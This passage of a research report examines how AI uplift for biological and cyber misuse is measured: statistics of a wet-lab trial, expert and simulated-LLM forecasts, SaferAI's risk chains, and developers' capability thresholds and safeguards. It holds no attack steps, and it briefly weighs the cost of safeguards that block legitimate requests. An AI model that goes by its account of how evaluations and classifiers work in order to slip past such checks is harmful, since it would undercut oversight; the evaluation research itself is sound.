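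Pooling requires assuming that the tasks are alike, and five tasks provide little information about how much the effects vary between tasks. Hong and colleagues compared how well the pooled and unpooled versions predicted results left out of the fitting. The pooled version scored −309.0 and the unpooled version −310.8, where higher is better, so the data hardly favour one over the other. They also say that the pooled estimate probably rules out more than a 2.62-fold effect on a typical task. The upper end of the interval for the core sequence is also 2.62, but the pooled figure comes from a different calculation and depends on the pooling assumption.

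A third option is an equivalence test, which is designed to show that an effect is small. Researchers choose a margin in advance and check whether a 90% interval lies entirely inside it, which lets them reject every effect beyond the margin in either direction. For example, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents rather than uplift, declared two conditions equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lay within five percentage points of zero. The researchers set this margin before the main runs but kept the record internally, so outsiders can't check the date.

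Active Site's result would fail that test. The 90% interval for the difference, calculated by the same method as the published 95% one, is about −8.3 to 5.4 points. If models made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded in both groups, researchers would need about 420 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. For misuse, only the upper limit matters, so about 300 per group would be enough. Before seeing the result, somebody must decide how much uplift is tolerable, and a generous margin makes the test easy to pass.

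### Many tests and movable thresholds

Testing more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Active Site's trial had four secondary outcomes, one for each of the later tasks. If models had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 19%. With 48 such tests, for 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups, it would be over 90%.

Holm's method, a common correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Among the people who attended nearly every session, the p-value for cell culture was 0.025, and multiplying it by four gives 0.10. Hong and colleagues did not correct their p-values because each task involved a distinct skill and they thought adjusting would be too conservative. Readers can reasonably disagree with this choice. A correction makes false alarms less likely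 but a real danger easier to miss, and in safety research missing a real danger may be worse.

Choosing the pass mark after seeing the data is harder to defend. For each task, Hong and colleagues defined full success and a partial goal, the milestone. The table gives the risk ratio for each.

| Task | Milestone | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 1.21 | 0.85 |
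| Virus production | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 1.97 | 1.58 |

Someone could try to show uplift by picking the higher figure in each row and reporting that models helped with every task, by 21% to 97%, or try to reassure people by picking the lower figures and reporting that models made two of the four tasks slightly harder. None of these differences is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues registered both measures in advance and published them, which prevents this kind of selection.

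Their late change to the pass mark for virus production is less worrying. They cut it to a fifth of the original amount because staff could not reach it with the participants' materials. They didn't yet know who had used a model, so they couldn't have chosen a mark to favour one group, and for this kind of change that matters more than when they made it.

### Threats that practitioners report

Confidence intervals show only the error from having a limited number of participants. In July and August 2025, researchers at RAND and several universities interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes nine problems the interviewees had met and nine possible solutions. RAND had published the work in March as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, with a warning that it might not have been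 peer reviewed. Hong is a co-author, so the interviews are partly researchers' account of their own field. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

The 16 studies discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split evenly between two groups, would have 80% power only to detect a rise from 6.6% to at least about 26%.

Paskov and colleagues consider model changes to be the only problem specific to language models. Developers can update a model, its safety filters or its tools during a study without telling the researchers. One interviewee saw a model start refusing more requests while keeping the same name, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches every participant at once, the two groups remain comparable, but the study measures the effect of a product that changed partway through.

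Leakage of models into the control group is an old problem in a more severe form. An interviewee pointed out that people in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Write u for the share of the model group that really uses a model, and c for the share of the control group that does. If everyone benefits equally:

measured difference = (u − c) × (p₁ − p₀)

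If 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one, but only 90% of the model group uses one and 30% of the control group does too, the measured difference is six points instead of ten. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI, each in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Leaving them out didn't change any conclusions, and they are too few to explain the result unless many others hid their use.

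User skill also affects the estimate. One interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, and more for the same person six months later. A study of beginners may therefore understate the uplift for experienced users.

Paskov and colleagues classify the problems by the type of conclusion they could undermine, not by whether they raise or lower the estimate. The directions in the table follow from comparing the groups.

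| Problem | Effect on measured uplift | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People in the control group use a model | Down | Block access, monitor use, offer an amnesty for admitting it |
| Participants pass on a model's advice to the control group | Down | Separate the groups by place or schedule |
| An update makes the model refuse more | Down | Get access to a fixed version |
| An update makes the model more capable | Up, compared with the original version | Get access to a fixed version |
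| Participants use AI less well than likely attackers | Down | Train them, measure their skill and balance the groups |
| The control group lacks tools that attackers already have | Up | Agree on standard control conditions |
| People with a model try harder because they expect it to help | Up | Hide the groups from assessors (a partial remedy) |
| The study tests only one route to an attack | Down, if the model helps more with other routes | Build shared libraries of tasks |
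| Readers apply the result to later, better models | Down, as an estimate for those models | Repeat the study |

Poor documentation keeps readers from finding out whether an estimate is biased, though it doesn't bias the estimate itself. One interviewee said that readers often can't tell from a developer's published summary whether participants had a day or a week. For dangerous subjects, the practitioners suggest giving full details only to approved readers and asking an advisory board what to publish. They also suggest treating staged product releases as natural experiments. This could work for research on productivity, but attacks are probably too rare for it.

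### Guidelines for trials

*STREAM*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, doesn't set rules for uplift trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that AI evaluation lacks design and reporting standards for such studies, and directs researchers to those of medicine and the social sciences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) attempts to fill the gap with 33 guidelines. Several address problems described above:

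- choose one primary outcome before the trial begins, and register the plan publicly
- analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the model
- measure skill with AI before assigning people to groups
- hide the groups from the people who score the results, and publish how closely the scorers agree
- report the size of the effect with its interval, and say in advance how large an effect would matter in practice

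The strictest guideline requires a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. The guidelines also advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. A study that follows both rules needs about 170 to 300 people per group for 80% power, while the median study in the RAND interviews had 110 people in total. Testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times as many people as testing the main effect.

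Requiring a low false-positive rate makes sense when a company claims its product helps office workers, but it could do harm in tests of dangerous capabilities if people treat a non-significant result as evidence of safety. At the 0.5% level, a trial the size of Active Site's would detect a doubling from 6.6% only about 8% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* does warn against concluding that there is no effect from a non-significant result, and it recommends equivalence tests for researchers who expect a small effect.

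The guidelines list threats to a trial, and many of the examples give the direction of the bias. Control participants who get discouraged inflate the measured effect, and those who work harder to compete with the model group shrink it. One example gets the direction wrong. It describes a trial in which the control participants who find the tasks hardest drop out, and concludes that this inflates the effect of AI. Those dropouts would shrink the effect, because they leave a more able control group. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by counting people who left early as failures.

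Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the 33 guidelines give better answers, as the guidelines' developers acknowledge. Some of the guidelines also conflict with security. Researchers can share the data and materials from a coding trial, but they can't safely publish participants' plans for a chemical weapon.

### Volunteers are not attackers

The gap between a trial's estimate and the uplift that matters has three parts:

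estimate − uplift for real attackers = sampling error + bias within the study + difference in setting

Only the sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, and quadrupling the number of participants halves it. Suppose a trial with 5,000 volunteers in each group found success rates of 10% without a model and 15% with one. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3.7 to 6.3 percentage points. If the true difference for attackers were ten points, the trial would underestimate it by half despite the narrow interval.

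Zhang and colleagues' computer tests show that a less realistic setting may give a more precise estimate. Their 4.16-fold estimate has an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, which excludes zero effect and has an upper end only 2.6 times the lower. But the tests are further from an attack than anything in Active Site's laboratory.

Even that laboratory differed from an attacker's situation in ways that could bias the estimate in either direction. Participants had the equipment and materials they needed, while an attacker would first have to get them. The trial understated uplift if models help with that step, but overstated how many extra people would succeed if the step stops almost everyone with or without a model. The researchers also banned participants from studying the tasks at home, which an attacker could do. A determined attacker might press a model harder for answers than a paid volunteer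 would, or might succeed without one.

Researchers can't recruit attackers to find out which of these differences matters most. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. They suggest combining the estimates with scenario analysis and forecasting when the question changes faster than any study can answer it.

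## How well do experts predict uplift and the harm that follows?

No trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack or how many would die in one, so evaluators who need those numbers ask experts. They also ask experts about uplift itself when they lack the time or money for a trial. Usually nobody finds out how accurate the answers were. Active Site's laboratory trial was a rare chance to compare forecasts of uplift with a measured result.

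### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, about its trial in August 2025. Before the results were in, the institute surveyed 77 people: 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity specialists and 30 superforecasters, whose past predictions were unusually accurate. They predicted what share of novices in each group would complete the core sequence of three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

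| | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The median forecaster expected about five times as many successes with models as there were, and the median virologist expected nearly eight times as many. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The difference between the virologists and everyone else in predicting success with models came closest to significance (p = 0.065).

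The virologists predicted uplift more accurately than success rates. Their medians imply that a model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8, and by a smaller ratio than any other forecast in the table. Their main mistake was expecting far too many novices to finish, with or without a model.

Some of the forecasters' error could also be due to chance. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate as high as about 15%, so the overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group may have been reasonable. The forecasts for the group with models are harder to explain by chance, because four successes among 77 people put the upper limit at about 13%, below even the superforecasters' 16%. The trial's interval for the ratio is wide enough to include both 2.0 and 2.3.

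Experts underestimated how soon models would do well on a written virology test, but overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of them thought that no model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Because the two errors were in opposite directions, shifting all the forecasts up or down would not have corrected both.

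### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

The 77 forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. A major outbreak was defined as one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists), the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small change is defensible, because the question was about 2028 and the trial tested models from mid-2025. The forecasters still expected some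 progress, with a median forecast for success with models of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030.

The answers were also much closer together the second time, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's result, and people may move towards the middle of a group without learning anything new about outbreaks.

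The institute then asked forecasters to imagine that the trial was repeated with newer models, and that 25% of people succeeded with a model and 5% without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the estimated risk roughly doubled for a fivefold uplift in the success rate. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%.

A simple calculation fits both answers. Suppose that a share x of the outbreak risk is proportional to novices' success in the laboratory and the rest doesn't depend on it. Then a fivefold uplift gives

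0.3% × [(1 − x) + 5x] = 0.7%

and x is one third. Doing the same for the tenfold increase, from 5% to 50%, gives 37%. The forecasters answered as if about a third of the risk depended on what novices can do. The rest might come from accidents in professional laboratories, for example, or from people who already have the skills. (These are group medians, and no individual need have reasoned this way.)

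The median expert in the earlier survey also put the annual risk at 0.3%, but raised it to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A model had done that by the time of the later survey, yet the median was still 0.3%, even with a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The two panels had different members, so individual experts may not have contradicted themselves. But experts probably gave the test less weight once a model had passed it than they had expected to.

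### Two rounds of estimates

A survey collects whatever its respondents happen to think. Structured elicitation tries to improve the answers by controlling how experts produce them. In a Delphi process, experts make estimates separately, learn what the others thought and why, and then revise their own. The IDEA protocol (short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi process with two rounds. Murray and colleagues, who developed their risk models at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used it as follows:

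1. Each expert studies the question and makes estimates alone.
2. The experts discuss their estimates and reasons as a group.
3. Each expert makes a second set of estimates alone.
4. The organisers combine the second set.

Having experts make their first estimates alone keeps a confident or senior colleague from setting everyone's starting point. Discussing the estimates afterward can reveal that two experts understood the question differently, which averaging their answers would not fix.

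For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. A range of 20% to 60% is a stronger claim from an expert who is 90% sure of it than from one who is 50% sure. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is also meant to make them less overconfident than they would be if asked for a 90% interval.

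An expert is well calibrated if the ranges they are 90% sure of contain the truth about 90% of the time. To test this, researchers need many questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute could score its forecasters on 12 questions about the trial, but SaferAI had no such answers for cyber crime. Instead, it tested whether a cybersecurity expert was paying attention by asking them to check 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified and supported with false reasons. The expert challenged all three. This is encouraging, but someone who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

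### SaferAI's models of cyber crime

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Written out with each step of the attack, their calculation is:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × damage per successful attack

Each p is the chance that one step succeeds if the previous step succeeded. The researchers took the baseline values from incident data and case studies, then asked how these values would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. For each factor, an expert considered five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time assuming that the model could solve that task and all the easier ones.

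Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The group worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert had to give estimates, with reasons, for ten factors at five levels of capability, making 50 sets in all, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters.

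The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Their closer agreement on probabilities doesn't show that they knew more about them, because a probability can't exceed 1. Estimates of 50% and 90% differ by less than a factor of two, while estimates of the number of attackers can differ tenfold.

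Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as confident when far from the average as when close to it. That may be overconfidence, but the expert could also have been right and the group wrong. Some answers were clearly odd. One expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the value for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability.

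To turn these answers into a total, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's range. For quantities, the mean of this distribution is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values are the limits of the fitted distribution. If an expert thinks 150 attacks most likely and the limits are 100 and 800, the mean is 250. A high upper limit therefore pulls the mean well above the best guess. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied them and repeated the process many times. The resulting distribution was so skewed that the mean risk was higher than the whole middle half of the simulated values. A few very high estimates had a large influence on the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

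### How errors multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a threat chain can turn modest disagreements between experts into large ones. Suppose an attack has four steps, and one expert thinks each step has a 20% chance of success while another thinks 40%. The first expert's estimate of overall success is then 0.16%, and the second's is 2.56%, which is 16 times as high.

The factor of 16 arises because all four differences point the same way. Independent errors would partly cancel, because some estimates would be too high and others too low. If a factor of two is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, n independent errors typically combine to a factor of 2 to the power √n. The second row of the table adds the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage, each with the same uncertainty.

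| Factors, each uncertain by a factor of two | Errors independent | All errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 4 | 16 |
| Four steps, actors, attempts and damage | about 6 | 128 |

Real errors are probably somewhere between these columns. An expert who overrates or underrates language models is likely to do so at every step. SaferAI's simulation therefore takes all the values in a run from the same expert. Mixing different experts' answers within a run would let their errors cancel and make the total look more certain than it is.

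Uplift expressed as a ratio is less sensitive to some of these errors. If an expert overestimates the chance of success by a factor of two at each of four steps, both with and without the model, the overall chances and the difference between them are 16 times too high, but the risk ratio is correct. Errors about how much the model helps affect both the difference and the ratio.

A chain can also give a misleading estimate if its steps are related, as the core tasks in Active Site's trial were. Multiplying the tasks' separate success rates gives figures that are far too low for both groups and puts the wrong group ahead. SaferAI reduces this problem by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. But its calculation doesn't link the factors outside the chain. For instance, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for more people attempting an attack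 if it became more likely to work.

### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine scenarios, far more than human experts could provide. For the other eight scenarios, it instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware scenario that the nine people had worked on. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large for the human experts as for the simulated ones. It is unknown which group was closer to the truth, because agreement with people is only a proxy for accuracy.

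The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the people did, but this is weak evidence because all five were the same model. If n estimates have errors with correlation r, they are equivalent to about n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A second round of estimates made no significant difference, whereas people in a Delphi process usually learn something from each other.

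The simulated experts sometimes contradicted themselves by estimating less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, although by definition it could also solve the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated total risk fell when attackers got the AI of late 2025. One reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall was an artefact of how they expressed uncertainty, because they had replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrower ones, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

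Models' general forecasting record is better than this might suggest, though it is easy to misread. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) uses the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It compares o3's score of 0.1352 with the experts' median of 0.0225 over 157 questions and concludes that the experts were far ahead. But the experts' mean was 0.1573, so if o3's score is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, o3 did about as well as they did. Those questions had answers that could be checked later, unlike most questions about uplift.

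Simulated experts can show with little effort which factors most influence a total, so researchers know where to focus human experts' time. They don't independently confirm the human estimates.

### From cyber crime to violence

Murray and colleagues think their method should also work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because these attacks also have an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. Righetti's model of epidemic terrorism already has this form. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and gave their own numbers. Their median estimate of the annual probability that an individual or small group causes an epidemic was 0.1% without the hypothetical AI system and 0.6% with it. Righetti's own estimates were 0.15% and about 1%. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, so the close agreement is weaker evidence that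 the estimates are accurate. Righetti describes a trade-off in which giving people more information also makes them more likely to anchor on it.

Shootings and stabbings meet the same three conditions, and they are common enough for police records to provide a baseline. The chain of steps is short and each step often succeeds, so errors in the probabilities compound less. But the estimate depends mainly on how many people attempt an attack and how many people they harm, and the cyber experts disagreed most when estimating quantities like these. SaferAI's method also needs a benchmark that reflects the kind of help being assessed. The researchers had none even for social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to a system), and it is hard to see which benchmark would show whether a chatbot strengthens someone's resolve to kill.

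SaferAI's experts estimated the average damage per attack. For mass-casualty weapons, such an average can also be hard to estimate by intuition, because most of the expected harm may come from a few extreme cases. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those cases separately, and add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

### What nobody can check

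Even cyber crime, where attacks happen constantly, has an uncertain baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $500 billion in annual damage worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The paper also applies the same kind of model to biological weapons, and finds too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

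For mass-casualty attacks, the lack of data will probably persist, because years without an attack provide little information. If the annual risk of a major outbreak is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without an outbreak would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take almost 250 such years. The absence of past attacks can rule out very high estimates, but it can't settle a fivefold disagreement like this one. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions even when using similar models.

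There is still a case for asking experts, because decisions about models depend on these quantities whether or not anyone writes them down. Estimating each step shows where two people disagree, while a claim of "a significant increase in risk" is too vague to be proved wrong. Experts can also compare policies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also made their models harder to misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The figures may be far off, but the experts thought these two measures together would remove most of the added risk.

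Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement, particularly after a computer has drawn thousands of samples from it. The samples reflect what the experts said about their own uncertainty, so they can't reveal an error that all the experts share. This objection is stronger for a total, such as expected deaths per year, than for a single step, which researchers can sometimes test. Active Site's trial tested laboratory skill and exposed an error that 77 forecasters had largely shared. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before uplift studies in cybersecurity for the same reason. For biological weapons, researchers could register predictions before each new laboratory trial, though this would test only the estimates of skill, not those of how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

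## When is uncertain evidence enough for a developer to act?

A developer usually has to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards before anyone has run a laboratory trial of it and without a reliable estimate of the harm it might cause. Several developers have written down in advance how they will decide. Anthropic describes its original commitments as conditional, with the company adding stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. A commitment like this needs a threshold, a way to test whether a model has reached it, and a rule for cases where the tests give no clear answer.

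### How the thresholds differ

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for models that help people with little training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that help create new weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.

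Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two thresholds. The lower, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher, CB-2, covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Size of the help or harm |
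|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help with known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | None stated | A new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or a full production cycle |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None stated | "Significant" help, with potential for catastrophic damage |
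| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists; harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |

A baseline fixed in 2021 or 2023 doesn't change when a rival releases a stronger model, but OpenAI and Anthropic both let rivals' models influence how they act on a threshold. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparison with rivals' models.

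The vaguest part of the threshold is how much help counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, that is either 100 people or a million.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the level for these weapons if its help to actors with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches such a level, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in certain domains. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, a vice president at the company, said that its models had not yet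 reached the critical level and that, if one did, the company would not launch it without appropriate safeguards.

None of these thresholds is designed for shootings or stabbings. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The companies handle smaller attacks mainly through their usage policies and rules about which requests their models should refuse.

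### Tests that can rule out danger but not prove it

OpenAI begins with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses. It decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are worrying or unclear, it can order a closer study, such as expert red teaming or laboratory work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then OpenAI's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment", and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine the decision. Neither company has a numerical rule like the one in Amazon's planning study.

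Automated tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that knows little virology probably can't help anyone make a virus, but one that knows a lot may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, therefore uses some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but not to establish that it has.

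Benchmarks alone were enough to assess the risk while models were bad at biology. METR argues that they no longer are, now that models outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. A trial would provide better evidence, but companies typically plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing its training. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers therefore often have to decide whether to release a model when they can neither demonstrate uplift nor rule it out.

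### Two precautions in 2025

Under a rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024, its staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, or the company would add safeguards. In May 2025, the company had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it decided that it could not clearly rule this out. The evidence included the small planning trial in which people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people without it, which made it harder to argue that the model was far from the threshold.

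Anthropic released Opus 4 with what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include safety classifiers and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said he expected some successors to the o3 model to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the High classification a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

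After a developer acts as a precaution, more testing can sometimes settle whether the model is dangerous enough to warrant it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. This is harder to settle in biology. Testers can check directly whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, but they would need to study novices to check whether it enables them to make a weapon.

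### Significant uplift below the threshold

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is harder to interpret. In the system card, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. The company also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and that the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

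The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires more than significant uplift. Suppose a well-funded team needs two years to develop a weapon with a leading specialist and has almost no chance without one. A model that cut the two years to one would help greatly, but the team would still need the specialist. The model would cross CB-2 only if it let the team do without the specialist at every stage, from designing the agent to deploying it. Anthropic made a related distinction for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5. It considered the model's uplift limited for people who could not develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

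To tell whether a model only helps a team or can also replace a specialist, an experiment would need three groups of equally well-resourced teams: one group with the model, one with a leading specialist, and one with neither. If the teams with the model did better than those with neither, the model would have helped them. If they also did as well as the teams with a specialist, the model could substitute for the specialist on the tasks tested.

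jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the system card, describes a tabletop study in which teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. That looks like evidence of substitution. It would be strong evidence only if the specialists were comparable to the few hundred people in Anthropic's definition and the exercise covered the whole process. A tabletop exercise also involves no laboratory work, so it can't show whether a design would function. The decision that Mythos 5 is below CB-2 therefore depends partly on how much difficulty remains in the practical steps, and outsiders have little basis for checking that.

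The threshold's wording had also changed two weeks before the system card came out. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold previously focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification. But a model can assist a team without replacing a specialist, so the new threshold seems harder to reach. Judgements from before and after the change therefore aren't directly comparable, although none of this shows that Anthropic changed the wording to suit Mythos 5.

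Anthropic also seems to have treated doubt differently in the two cases. In 2025, it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, so it acted as if the model had. In 2026, it treated a close call on the higher threshold as not crossed. Under the current policy, the test is whether the company believes a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it easier to conclude that the model hasn't than if the company had to rule it out.

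The practical effect may have been small. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It had already added new classifiers to Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, because of the risk from the model's cybersecurity and biology abilities. OpenAI's equivalent decision has larger consequences, because its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI is rewriting that framework, so it may soon change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

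### How probable does uplift have to be?

A developer can make two mistakes. A false alarm burdens a harmless model with safeguards, and a miss leaves a dangerous one without them. Write q for the probability that a model gives dangerous uplift, H for the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C for the cost of the safeguards, including the cost to legitimate users whose requests they block. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if

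q × H > C, or equivalently q > C / H

As an invented example, suppose safeguards cost $20 million a year to run and block three million legitimate requests a year, each worth $10 to the user. C is then $50 million a year. Suppose also that a dangerous model would raise the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that safeguards would prevent half of this increase. H is then $500 million a year, and the break-even probability is 10%. The table shows the annual costs if q is 30%, excluding the harm that would occur even with safeguards.

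| | Model is dangerous (30%) | Model is harmless (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
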